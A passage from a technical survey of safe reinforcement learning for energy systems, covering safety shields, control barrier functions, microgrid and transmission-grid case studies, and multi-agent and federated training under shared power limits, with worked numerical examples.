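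A fallback has drawbacks too. According to Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, it makes poor use of training data and can't handle equality constraints, such as an energy balance. Their shield combines the two methods by projecting an unsafe action if a small correction is enough and using the fallback otherwise. The starting score was 92.4%, up from 86.1% with projection alone.

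### Computing the recoverable states in advance

All these methods require the shield to recognise safe actions. An action is safe only if it leads to a recoverable state, one from which the controller can avoid all later breaches. For a small system, a program can find all such states before training begins.

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield by treating control as a game between the controller and an opponent. The controller picks the actions, and the opponent picks any behaviour that the model of the system allows, such as the highest inflow and no outflow. The program first removes every state that breaks the rule. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in the remaining states. For the water tank, the game has 602 states,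 and building the shield took less than a second.

A shield for the house battery could use the recoverable states from the earlier evening-peak example, in which the battery must hold at least 4 kWh by 5 p.m. If the battery holds 3 kWh at 4 p.m. and the network's output would leave it idle for the hour, the shield blocks the action.

Finding every recoverable state quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With ten values for each variable, four variables give 10,000 combinations and ten variables give ten billion. Krasowski and colleagues report that one of the most general methods, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond about four continuous variables. Other methods scale better but can represent only certain shapes of safe set.

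### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the list of recoverable states with a formula. The engineer chooses a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the state changes at a rate of m(s) + b(s)a, where a is the action, the shield permits only actions that satisfy

∇h(s)·(m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with it, so h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set but must not fall on its edge.

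Suppose the battery must keep a reserve of 4 kWh and currently holds 6 kWh. Then h, the stored energy minus the reserve, is 2 and changes at a rate of a, ignoring losses. If α multiplies h by 0.5 per hour, the condition is a ≥ −1. If the network proposes discharging at 5 kW, the shield reduces this to 1 kW. With 5 kWh stored, it would allow only 0.5 kW.

A larger α makes the shield less cautious, but α can't be raised indefinitely if the controller acts in steps. With α at 60 per hour and the battery 0.05 kWh above the reserve, the shield allows discharging at 3 kW, which brings the battery exactly to the reserve in one minute. With any larger α, a controller that acts once a minute could take the battery below the reserve.

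The formula works only if h accounts for what the controller can still do. The car in the earlier example travels at speed v towards a wall x metres away and can brake at up to 5 m/s². If h were x, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't depend on braking, so the condition wouldn't indicate how hard to brake. Subtracting the stopping distance gives h = x − v²/10. At 20 m/s and 41 m from the wall, h is 1 m, and with α at 1 per second the shield requires braking at 4.75 m/s² or more. The stopping distance is easy to calculate for a car on a straight road, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that a suitable h is hard to find in general, especially among moving obstacles.

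### Simulating a fallback plan

A shield can also check for recoverability while the controller is running. Before it passes on an action, it simulates that action followed by a fallback plan, such as braking to a stop. It accepts the action only if the simulated run stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely. If the check fails, the controller carries out the next step of the last fallback plan that passed.

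The safety argument is by induction, starting from an initial safe plan. When the shield accepts an action, it already has a new safe plan to follow afterward. When it rejects one, the system can still follow the rest of the old plan. The shield therefore needs only one safe plan at a time, rather than the full set of recoverable states.

With 3 kWh in the battery at 4 p.m., the fallback is to charge at 2 kW until 5 p.m. The network proposes to stay idle for one minute. Charging for the remaining 59 minutes would bring the battery to 4.97 kWh, so the shield accepts the proposal. If the battery is still at 3 kWh at 4:30 p.m., another idle minute would leave time to reach only 3.97 kWh, so the shield rejects it and starts charging the battery.

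A more elaborate shield uses an optimiser to find the action closest to the network's proposal that can begin a safe plan. This is model predictive control, the planning method used in the building experiments on penalties, with closeness to the proposal as its objective. It intervenes less than a fixed fallback but must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

### Shields without a certain model

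Some systems are too random or too poorly understood for any of these checks. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, designed a shield that needs no model of the system. It protects a budget of expected cost rather than a hard limit. The controller's state includes the remaining budget, and a second neural network, the cost critic, learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the network's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates as safest. Leaving out discounting, the share of that safest action is

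λ = (c − x) / (c − c_safe)

Here x is the budget, c is the expected number of breaches from the proposed action, and c_safe is the expected number from the safest action. If the budget is 0.1, c is 0.4 and c_safe is 0.05, then λ is 0.86. The controller therefore takes the safest action 86% of the time, and the expected number of breaches equals the budget.

The method's guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's error is never more than Δ, the expected total cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 could put the cost over budget by up to 10, which is as much as the largest budget in the paper's tests.

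In those tests, on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mostly kept its average cost within the budget, even during training. Most of the other algorithms exceeded the budget. The main exception, PPO-Saute, was at least as safe but earned very little reward on the two tasks where a robot must reach a goal among hazards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method earned more on those two tasks, though less than some unsafe algorithms. These results are averages, so individual runs can still exceed the budget.

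Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate the recoverable set from recorded data. From any state in this set, some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For a controller that acts once a minute, N = 60 and ε = 0.01 means at least a 99% chance of staying inside for an hour. Their program estimates these probabilities by regression, subtracts a margin for statistical error and keeps only the states that still meet the 1 − ε threshold. The shield then permits actions that the estimate supports.

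The paper assumes that the system's probabilities are a linear function of known features, and that the engineer can supply a small initial safe set. The proof also covers only a set chosen independently of the data. In practice, the shield would use the same data to find the set and keep enlarging it as the controller collects more. The paper acknowledges that the formal certificate doesn't automatically cover this repeated updating.

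### Learning behind a shield

When a shield changes an action, the learner has to record what happened. Suppose the network proposes +5, the shield sends +2 and the reward is 2. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four possible records, where p is a penalty for triggering the shield:

| What the learner stores | Record |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | +5 earned 2 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | +5 earned 2 − p |
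| Executed action | +2 earned 2 |
| Both | +2 earned 2, and +5 earned 2 − p |

Which action to record depends partly on the algorithm. Some algorithms, such as PPO, assume that every recorded action came from the current policy, so recording the shield's +2 when the policy chose +5 distorts their updates. Others, such as SAC (soft actor-critic), can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

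Ceusters and colleagues store both records in their fallback method. In their second method, the shield rejects an unsafe action, records a penalty and queries the network again until it outputs a safe one. This needs no fallback, but the network may need many attempts if few actions are safe. In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, the network outputs a ranked list of actions instead. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and the learner can update its estimates for several actions at once.

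Shielded learning can keep the usual convergence guarantees because the shield acts as part of the learner's environment. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, this requires the shield to respond the same way each time the same situation arises, and may require giving the learner the shield's internal state. In the water tank, for example, the shield's response depends on how long ago the valve last moved.

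Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to penalise a learner when the shield intervenes. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and the penalised controllers beat the unshielded average. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world with a moving opponent, only a shielded learner without penalties found the best route. The microgrid study below also found that a penalty made the controller worse. The results may differ because of how close the best policy is to the safety limits. A hovering drone should stay well away from its limits anyway, so the penalty and the reward favour the same behaviour. But a controller that saves fuel by switching off generators has to work close to the point where the shield intervenes.

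### A microgrid for a remote village

The most detailed test of a shield on an energy system comes from Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) simulates a village with no connection to the main grid. Demand ranges from 180 to 540 kW. A wind turbine supplies up to 400 kW, two fuel generators have a nominal capacity of 400 kW each, and a battery stores 672 kWh and can deliver 600 kW. The controller must save fuel without wearing out the battery.

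Each of the two generators needs a three-minute warm-up at 100 kW to start and a five-minute cool-down at zero output to stop. Once on, it must run for at least 30 minutes. In normal operation it must produce between 120 and 400 kW, with another 40 kW available in emergencies. An international standard limits its average output over the last 48 hours of operation to 70% of nominal capacity, or 280 kW. The generators must start and stop in a fixed order and run at the same percentage of capacity. The battery must stay between 10% and 90% full, or above 5% in an emergency. Supply must equal demand at every one-minute step, because a shortage is a critical failure.

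A single shield for all these rules would be hard to design and check. Nekoei and colleagues instead built a hierarchy of small shields that follows the physical structure of the microgrid. Each generator has a shield for its own run times and power limits, and a shield above these handles the generators' starting order and the equal sharing of load. The battery has its own shield, and the top shield balances the whole microgrid. Each shield has a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the equipment below it, so the top shield can predict how the lower ones will respond to a command. Other researchers divide shields among several learning agents.

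Each minute, the learned controller decides only whether to start a generator, stop one or do neither, and how much power the battery should supply or absorb. The top shield follows the battery command where possible, then uses wind before fuel to meet demand. If supply and demand still don't match, it adjusts the battery and, as a last resort, uses the generators' emergency capacity.

Stopping a generator is the hardest decision to check. The generator can then be unavailable to meet demand for up to eight minutes while it cools down and warms up again. If there is no wind, both generators are unavailable and demand is at its maximum of 540 kW, the battery would have to supply 72 kWh in that time, about 11% of its capacity. Stopping may therefore be safe when the battery is half full but not when it is nearly empty.

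The shield therefore simulates one minute of the proposed command, followed by eight minutes of trying to start the generators. In the worst-case simulation, emergency reserves are available, but demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates in the historical data while the controller drains the battery as fast as it can. A second simulation holds demand and wind constant but excludes the reserves, to avoid relying on them routinely. If either simulation shows a shortage, the shield changes "stop" to "do nothing", or "do nothing" to "start". The check doesn't use weather or demand forecasts, so forecast errors can't affect it.

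Nekoei and colleagues trained controllers with SAC on 100,000 simulated minutes, or about 69 days, and repeated the training ten times. They tested each controller on the first ten days of every month from February to November, 100 days in all. The shielded controllers used 24% less fuel than a rule-based policy in industrial use, with similar battery wear, and broke none of the rules.

A Lagrangian version of SAC also learned to avoid shortages but used more fuel than the shielded controller. A controller trained and tested without the nine-minute check, but with a fixed penalty for shortages, also used more fuel and occasionally caused shortages. When the researchers kept the shield but penalised its interventions during training, the controller became more cautious, kept generators on longer and performed worse than without the penalty.

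The demand and wind data were real, but the microgrid was simulated. The digital twins received exact measurements and followed the same rules as the simulated equipment, so the test did not cover inaccurate or outdated twins. Training also drew its starting times from the whole year of data, apparently including the test days, so the saving might be smaller in a new year. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because each decision, including the simulations, took less than 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor.

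### Switching lines in a transmission grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) applied a simpler shield to transmission lines. Power spreads over all the lines of a grid, so disconnecting one line can relieve another that is overloaded. In each step, the learned policy can disconnect one line or do nothing. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and, if any line would carry more than 98% of its rated load, replaces the action with doing nothing.

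Malik tested this shield with a flat policy and with a hierarchical one, in which a high-level policy sets goals for the grid's layout. Both policies were trained on a 14-node grid. One test forced a line out of service on that grid, and another used a much larger grid without retraining. Runs lasted at most 200 steps. A peak load above 1 means a line exceeded its rating.

| Test and controller | Steps survived | Peak load | Vetoes per run |
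|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with outage, flat | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid with outage, flat and shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid with outage, hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, flat | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid, shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid, hierarchy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid, hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

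On the small grid, Malik's shield tripled the flat policy's survival time, but the average peak load was still 14% over the limit, probably because of the shield's fallback. The fallback is to do nothing, and the shield doesn't check whether that is safe. After an outage, a line may already be overloaded or about to become so. The microgrid's shield, by contrast, accepts a command only if the simulated fallback works.

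The results on the large grid are less favourable to the shield than the paper's conclusions suggest. The flat policy also survived every step without a shield, with almost the same peak load as the full system. The shield did lower the hierarchical policy's peak load, from 0.98 to 0.87. The paper still contains an instruction to insert its charts, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

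### The cost of caution

A shield that plans for the worst case gives up reward whenever the worst case doesn't happen. If someone might switch on a 2 kW kettle before the controller's next decision, the shield has to cap charging at 0 kW instead of +2 kW. The house then loses all the reward from charging in every step when the kettle stays off.

Even a shield that interferes as little as possible may block actions when the real system is much less dangerous than its model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action their shield blocks, some system consistent with the model could end in a breach. A vague model is consistent with more systems, so the shield blocks more actions, and the engineer can often recover reward by measuring the system better. For example, a smart plug that reported the kettle's state and delayed its start by a second would let the battery charge at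 2 kW whenever the kettle was off.

The experiments suggest that shields often hinder learning and performance only slightly, and can even improve them. Krasowski and colleagues' shielded controllers learned about as fast as unshielded ones or faster, partly because they had fewer actions to explore. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The microgrid's shield allowed for the worst historical changes in demand and wind, yet its controller used less fuel than those trained to be safe through penalties. A shield doesn't ensure good performance, though. When Nekoei and colleagues put a random controller behind theirs, it followed every rule but performed poorly.

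### Errors in the shield's model

If the water tank's valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of the 2 assumed in the model, opening it at 93 litres can raise the level to 102, and the tank overflows even though the shield allowed the action. Alshiekh and colleagues call this need for a model the "main downside" of their approach. Their shield's guarantee explicitly excludes cases where the system does something the model rules out. These count as wins for the controller in the game, and the shield no longer has to prevent a breach.

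They reply that some such knowledge is necessary, because nobody can tell which actions are safe in a given state without it. The model can also be much simpler than the system. The tank's shield needs a model of the range of possible flows but not of the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover. Wider ranges protect against errors but make the shield more cautious. Krasowski and colleagues also describe methods by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that compare each observed change with the model, so that the controller can at least detect a mismatch.

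Another approach is to improve the model during operation. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) point out that even a simple energy balance depends on efficiencies that engineers may not know exactly and that decline with age. Their shield updates its constraint functions as new data arrive. After training, the controller with updated constraints scored 104.9% of the unshielded benchmark, compared with 103.4% for projection with fixed constraints. These scores measure performance, and the shield can still approve an unsafe action until new data have corrected an error in its constraints.

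### Controllers that rely on their shield

If the learner stores only that proposing +5 led to a reward of 2, it gets no signal favoring +2, because both proposals lead to the same action and reward. The final policy may therefore keep proposing +5. The house stays within its limit while the shield is on, but if a technician bypasses the shield during maintenance, the battery charges at 5 kW and the house draws 13 kW.

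Penalizing interventions makes a controller less likely to rely on the shield but doesn't rule it out. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield must stay active after training, with or without the penalty, since the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. If the shield is permanent, relying on it does no harm in normal operation, and the microgrid results suggest that training the controller to avoid interventions can waste fuel. The engineer then has to treat the shield as part of the controller and give its sensors, software and power supply the same attention. If the shield might fail independently of the controller, a penalty or a second safeguard, such as a relay, is easier to justify.

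Recording the number of interventions is also useful after installation, because a sudden rise can mean that demand has changed, a sensor has drifted or the policy has reached situations that were absent from its training. In Malik's outage test, the shield vetoed the flat policy about once every seven steps and the hierarchical policy once every 800. On the large grid, it vetoed the hierarchical policy far more often, about once every 16 steps, although the policy's peak load there barely changed.

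## Multi-agent and federated training under a shared limit

Suppose five houses on one street each have a battery, a learned controller and a perfect shield. Each house uses 8 kW and electricity is cheap, so each battery charges at 2 kW. Every house then draws 10 kW, the most its connection agreement allows, but together they draw 50 kW through a transformer rated for 40 kW. The houses' ordinary demand takes up all 40 kW, so one battery can charge only if another discharges at the same rate, and no controller can detect this from its own house's meter.

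The simplest remedy is a fixed share of 8 kW per house. This wastes capacity, because a family on holiday may use 1 kW and leave 7 kW that the neighbours can't use. It also works only if every house can keep to its share. If one house uses 10 kW and its battery is empty, while the other four use 6 kW each and charge at 2 kW, the street draws 42 kW. The four could prevent the overload by charging at 1.5 kW, but they have no way of knowing that they need to.

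Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers, called agents, in one shared environment, so that they can learn to divide the capacity according to need.

### Attributing a joint breach

Training has to change the actions that caused a breach, but a cost for the whole street doesn't show which actions those were. Suppose each of five houses has a demand of 8 kW, one battery charges at 2 kW and the other four are idle. The street is 2 kW over its 40 kW limit. Dividing the excess equally assigns 0.4 kW to each house. Dividing it in proportion to import assigns 0.48 kW to the house that is charging and 0.38 kW to each of the others, even though their batteries are idle.

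A counterfactual rule compares the excess with what it would have been if one house had stayed idle. It assigns the whole 2 kW to the house that charged, which seems right. But suppose total demand falls to 38 kW and two houses charge at 2 kW each. The excess is again 2 kW, and either house could have prevented it alone, so the rule assigns 2 kW to each. The total assigned is 4 kW, twice the actual excess.

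Giving every agent the same penalty can stop a team from learning. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three warehouse robots that carry one large load towards an obstacle. One robot has to push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and they end up deadlocked.

The method records a cost only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far. If the load overlaps the obstacle by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 m in successive steps, the costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap. The method then differentiates a smooth robustness score through a model of the robots' motion to find how strongly each robot's action influenced the result. If the three influences at the second step are 4, 1 and 1, the robots' costs are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is still 0.2, so the attribution changes each robot's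 share of the cost but not the total.

This method raised the rate of safe and successful runs in the load-carrying task by a factor of 1.6 to 5.1 compared with other constrained methods. The rate improved by 11.1% in a navigation task, and throughput was 50–68% higher in a simulated traffic network.

The method needs a differentiable model of the system. It also ignores the direction of an influence and measures only its size, so a robot that steered away from the obstacle can receive as large a share of the cost as one that steered towards it. On the street, the method would divide the cost equally, because a kilowatt loads the transformer by the same amount whichever house draws it. It would be more useful for a voltage limit, where the effect of a kilowatt can differ between houses. If one battery raises the voltage by 0.004 pu per kilowatt and another by 0.002, the first would receive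 two-thirds of the cost.

### Central critics and a price on capacity

Agents are often trained together and run separately. During training, a central *critic*, a network that estimates future reward or cost, receives the state of every house. Each policy receives only the data its own house will have after training, so it can then run without the critic. The critic can learn that a fifth battery charging at 6 p.m. overloads the transformer, which no single house's data would reveal. The policies still can't observe what the neighbours are doing, so each has to learn behaviour that is safe in combination with the others' behaviour.

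The agents can also share one multiplier λ, which training adjusts according to the street's total load. Each house's agent then maximises its own reward minus λ for every kilowatt the house draws, so λ penalises the use of transformer capacity.

Suppose the benefit of charging at a kW is v·a − a²/2, where v is 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the five houses. At a price of λ, the best action for each house is v − λ. At a price of 2, the best action for the first house would be to charge at 3 kW, but its own connection caps it at 2. The street draws 44 kW, so the price rises. At a price of 3, the actions are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 kW, and the street draws exactly 40 kW. The houses with the lowest v discharge so that others can charge, although each house uses only its own v and the common price.

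The price works much worse when every house earns the same reward for charging. If each kilowatt earns 1 everywhere, all five batteries jump between charging at 2 kW and discharging at 5 kW, much as the single battery did, and the street's load swings between 50 kW and 15 kW. The load can average 40 kW and still exceed the transformer's limit 71% of the time. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that MAPPO-Lagrangian, the standard multi-agent method with multipliers, does not guarantee hard constraints.

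*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, which introduced that method, also extends CPO to several agents. The agents update one after another, and each accounts for the earlier agents' changes when improving the team's reward. If two houses adjust at once to use the same 2 kW of spare capacity, they exceed the shared limit by 2 kW. Taking turns means the second house can detect that the capacity is already in use. Zheng and colleagues mention a related method, IsCPO, that puts the agents in random order and passes on information about a shared cost.

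The paper proves that every joint policy along the way meets its expected-cost constraints and that the reward never falls. The proof bounds the new cost for agent i:

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν × (sum of all agents' policy changes)

where ν = 4γA / (1 − γ)² and A is the largest effect that one action can have on the expected cost. Each agent can therefore watch only its own estimated cost, provided that everyone's changes are small. They have to be very small. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. If five battery controllers with a standard deviation of 1 kW each moved their mean action by 4.5 watts, the last term would already be about 2. As with CPO, practical versions take larger steps and lose the proof.

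The theorem also assumes that each agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action. A transformer's load depends on all the agents' actions at once, so a limit on that load doesn't fit the assumption directly. An engineer could add the latest total load to the state, but the cost of an overload would then appear one step late.

### Shields for several agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) first describes a central shield, which checks the joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes as few agents' actions as possible. If two houses each tried to charge a battery at 2 kW with only 2 kW to spare, the shield would block only one of them. A central shield is hard to scale because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five batteries with four possible actions each have 1,024 joint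 actions, and twenty have about a trillion. On grid maps where robots had to avoid collisions, the program that builds the shield could not produce a central one for more than two robots.

Each *factored shield* guards one area of the map and the robots in it. A robot at a border requests to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is if the next shield rejects the request. Because that can happen, the robot's current shield can't let another robot take its place in advance. In two tests with four agents and 20,000 training runs, unshielded agents collided about 207 and 14,419 times, and agents with factored shields never did. But waiting at borders can reduce the reward. On one map, two robots earned a reward of 74 with a central shield and 38 with factored shields.

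In the same experiments, raising the penalty for a collision did not eliminate collisions among robots that learned independently, and on two maps the robots stopped trying to reach their targets.

A shield against collisions can be factored into smaller shields because only nearby robots can collide. Every house on a street loads the same transformer at all times, so the transformer's shield has to cover all of them. A city could still use a separate shield for each transformer.

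Both kinds of shield need communication at every step. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis remove this need in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by splitting a central shield into local ones before training. Every combination of locally permitted actions must then be safe. Suppose two houses have 2 kW to spare between them and each can charge at 0 or 2 kW. The safe pairs are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If both local shields permitted charging, the houses could choose (2, 2), which exceeds the limit. The algorithm starts from one safe pair and adds actions one at a time, keeping each only if every new combination is safe. In this example, it lets one house charge and keeps the other idle, which the paper calls giving one agent "right of way".

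The loss was small in the collision tests. Out of 25 joint actions for two robots, the central shield allowed 23.3 on average and the local shields 22.1, because the robots were seldom in each other's way. Neither kind of shield allowed a collision. The loss would be larger on a busy street, where the houses compete for the same capacity every evening. The algorithm also needs a central shield to start from, and all agents must observe the same safety information. The same group's *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* relaxes the second requirement.

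A fixed priority rule may favor the wrong house. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses guarantees between agents instead. If the second house guarantees that it will stay idle, the first house's shield can safely let it charge. A program checks all the guarantees together before training, so each agent can rely on those of the others. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also uses guarantees, but it puts the agents in a fixed order, and each can rely only on the guarantees of those before it.

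Adalat and colleagues' program prepares a library of safe contracts. The learner tries them in turn, switching only between runs, and favours those that yield the most reward. In the largest problems, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390. On three of the six benchmarks, local shields without promises could not enforce the chosen rule. However, the best safe behaviour is available only if some contract in the library permits it, and the learner is not guaranteed to settle on that contract.

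The constraint from a control barrier function can be divided between robots in a similar way. Suppose two robots are 6 m apart and must stay at least 2 m apart, so the barrier function h, the distance to spare, is 4 m. With α at 0.5 per second, their combined approach speed may not exceed αh, or 2 m/s. If each robot is responsible for half, each may approach at up to 1 m/s without knowing what the other will do. A heavily loaded robot could take 75% of the allowance and an empty one 25%. The division is safe as long as the shares add up to no more than 100%. If both robots assume they have 75%, their combined approach speed could reach 3 m/s. Zheng and colleagues cite methods that learn such shares or adjust them to the situation.

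### Averaging the parameters of safe controllers

The methods so far pool data during training. Household consumption shows when people are at home, and companies may not want to reveal how they run their plants. Federated training keeps the data on site. A server sends every site the same network, each site trains it on its own data for a while, and the server combines the results. In *federated averaging*, the usual method, it takes the mean of the parameters:

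θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

It then sends θ back and a new round begins.

Averaging the parameters of safe controllers can produce an unsafe one. For example, a controller with two parameters, u and v, might charge the battery at u × v kW. If one site has learned (2, 1) and another (1, 2), both charge at 2 kW, which is within the limit when demand is 8 kW. The averaged parameters are (1.5, 1.5), which give a charging rate of 2.25 kW and break the limit at both sites. If the sites had learned (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4), the averaged controller would charge at 5.06 kW.

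For this controller, the error has an exact formula:

output of the average = average of the outputs − (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂) / 4

If the output depended linearly on the parameters, the last term would vanish, and averaging two controllers that stay at or below 2 kW would always produce one that does too. But a neural network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, as u × v does, so its output isn't linear in its parameters. Averaging frequently helps because the sites have less time to drift apart. If u is 0.1 higher at one site and v is 0.1 higher at the other, the error is 0.0025 kW. That may be negligible for an electrical transformer, but frequent averaging doesn't bound how far a large network's parameters drift.

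Averaging can also fail without any such error. If one site may charge at up to 2 kW and another at up to 4 kW, an average output of 3 kW exceeds the first site's limit. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) describes this problem in critics, the networks that predict the range of possible returns. Averaging them blurs the differences between sites, and the resulting behaviour may be unsafe for some sites. The paper proposes averaging only the critics and letting each site keep its own policy.

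Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same design for a different reason. Ordinary federated training treats the sites as separate copies of a problem, but a voltage change in one microgrid affects the next. They trained controllers for three connected microgrids to restore the voltage after an attacker altered the inverters' settings. The averaged critic carries information about the neighbours' behaviour, and each policy stays local. A later paper, *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), moved the trained controllers to a real-time hardware test bed. The reward penalises voltages more than 1% from normal, but the method has no hard constraint against them.

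### Five farms on one feeder

*Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (Haider and Mason, July 2026) presents DairyGridEnv, the most direct test of federated training under a shared limit. In this simulation, five dairy farms share a local supply line (a feeder) with a capacity of 12 units. Each farm uses about 1.5 units and has a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 2 units. That leaves about 4.5 units for charging, and if all five batteries charge at full power, the load exceeds the feeder's capacity by about 5.5 units. Each controller receives the price, its farm's demand and its battery's charge level, but not the load on the feeder.

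A farm's reward at each step is minus its energy cost, minus 20 for every unit by which the feeder is overloaded. After each run of 40 steps and some local training, the server combines the five networks, but not equally. The best rule in the study gives farm i a weight

wᵢ ∝ max(ε, Rᵢ − αVᵢ − lowest score)

Each farm's score is R − αV, where R is its average reward and V is its share of the overload, which is divided among the farms according to how much they import. Here, α is 1 and ε is a tiny number. If the five scores are −10, −12, −15, −18 and −20, the farms' weights are 40%, 32%, 20%, 8% and almost zero, so the worst farm's network is practically ignored.

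Haider and Mason trained for 30 rounds and repeated everything with five random seeds. The violation in the table is each farm's share of the overload, summed over a run.

| Weighting rule | Mean reward | Mean violation | Farms with any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (federated averaging) | −50.7 | 9.77 | 100% |
| Reward only | −27.8 | 4.04 | 40% |
| Violation only | −41.0 | 7.41 | 80% |
| Ratio of reward to violation | −46.3 | 9.76 | 80% |
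| Reward minus violation | −16.1 | 0.90 | 40% |

The best rule cut the mean violation from 9.77 to 0.90 and the average largest overload per run from 4.57 to 0.79 units. The improvement over equal weights is statistically significant even with five seeds. With real demand data from Finland, the violation fell from 12.90 to 2.26, and with data from German dairy farms it fell from 0.92 to almost zero. Every test used simulated prices.

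Violations remained for 40% of farms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.55 across seeds. Two seeds with violations at every farm and three with none would give these figures. That pattern is plausible because any overload counts against every farm that is importing power. The 40% therefore probably reflects two training runs in five producing a controller that overloads the feeder, rather than two farms in five causing violations.

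The violation term may not be responsible for the best rule's result. When the feeder carries 13.2 units, a farm that imports 0.5 units more than its neighbour is charged an extra 0.045 for the violation but pays about 5 more for energy. The penalty of 20 per unit is the same for every farm, so it cancels out of the comparison. With α at 1, the best rule therefore comes close to weighting farms by reward alone, and much of the gap between 0.90 and 4.04 may be chance. A test with a much larger α would settle whether the violation term contributes.

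The simulation's published equations also have a flaw that affects all the rules. They keep a battery's stored energy between empty and full but do not limit its power accordingly, so an empty battery can keep supplying its farm and relieving the feeder.

Violations were much smaller under central training. Three controllers trained with access to the whole system had mean violations of 0.022 to 0.025, whether they used a fixed penalty, a multiplier or neither. At their worst moments, they still exceeded the feeder's capacity by 0.4 to 0.5 units. Haider and Mason conclude that the task is fairly easy under full coordination and that enforcing the limit through separate updates is the difficult part. Their federated controllers also all have the same parameters and receive the same price, so they tend to charge at the same time.

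The federated version is less private than it may seem. The farms don't send their records to the server, but a coordinator has to run them in step and observe their joint actions to calculate the overload and divide it up. A meter on the feeder could measure the total without those observations, but dividing it among the farms according to their imports requires a figure for every farm.

### Sites with different limits

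Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, consider sites that have the same task but each observe only one of several constraints. The goal is a single policy that meets them all. Each site i maximises its own part of the Lagrangian:

Lᵢ = J/N + λᵢ(dᵢ − Cᵢ)

J is the common return, and Cᵢ and dᵢ are site i's own cost and budget. The N parts sum to the Lagrangian for the whole problem. Each site updates its policy and multiplier for several steps, and then the server averages the policies.

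In three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, sites that trained alone met their own constraint but violated the one they couldn't observe. The federated policy met every constraint and performed about as well as a policy trained with all of them visible.

The accompanying proof covers a version for simpler policies, and its guarantee is weak for a hard limit. It bounds the excess cost averaged over all the policies produced during training, but the algorithm returns one of those policies at random. The battery with a multiplier would satisfy this kind of guarantee even though seven of its ten policies overloaded the connection. Halving the error takes four times as many updates, and the error grows with the number of sites.

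A single policy that meets every site's limit must hold all sites to the strictest one. If three houses have connections of 9, 10 and 12 kW, none may draw more than 9 kW. Engineers can avoid this by making each site's limit an input to the policy, if the site operators agree to that use.

*First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) gives each of ten sites its own cost budget in the cart-and-pole task. It constrains the worst site instead of the average, so a good average can't hide one bad site. A softmax function gives the most weight to the sites furthest over budget. With a sharpness of 1, three sites that are 2 under budget, exactly on budget and 1 over would have weights of 4%, 26% and 71%. The constraint at each site is still on expected cost.

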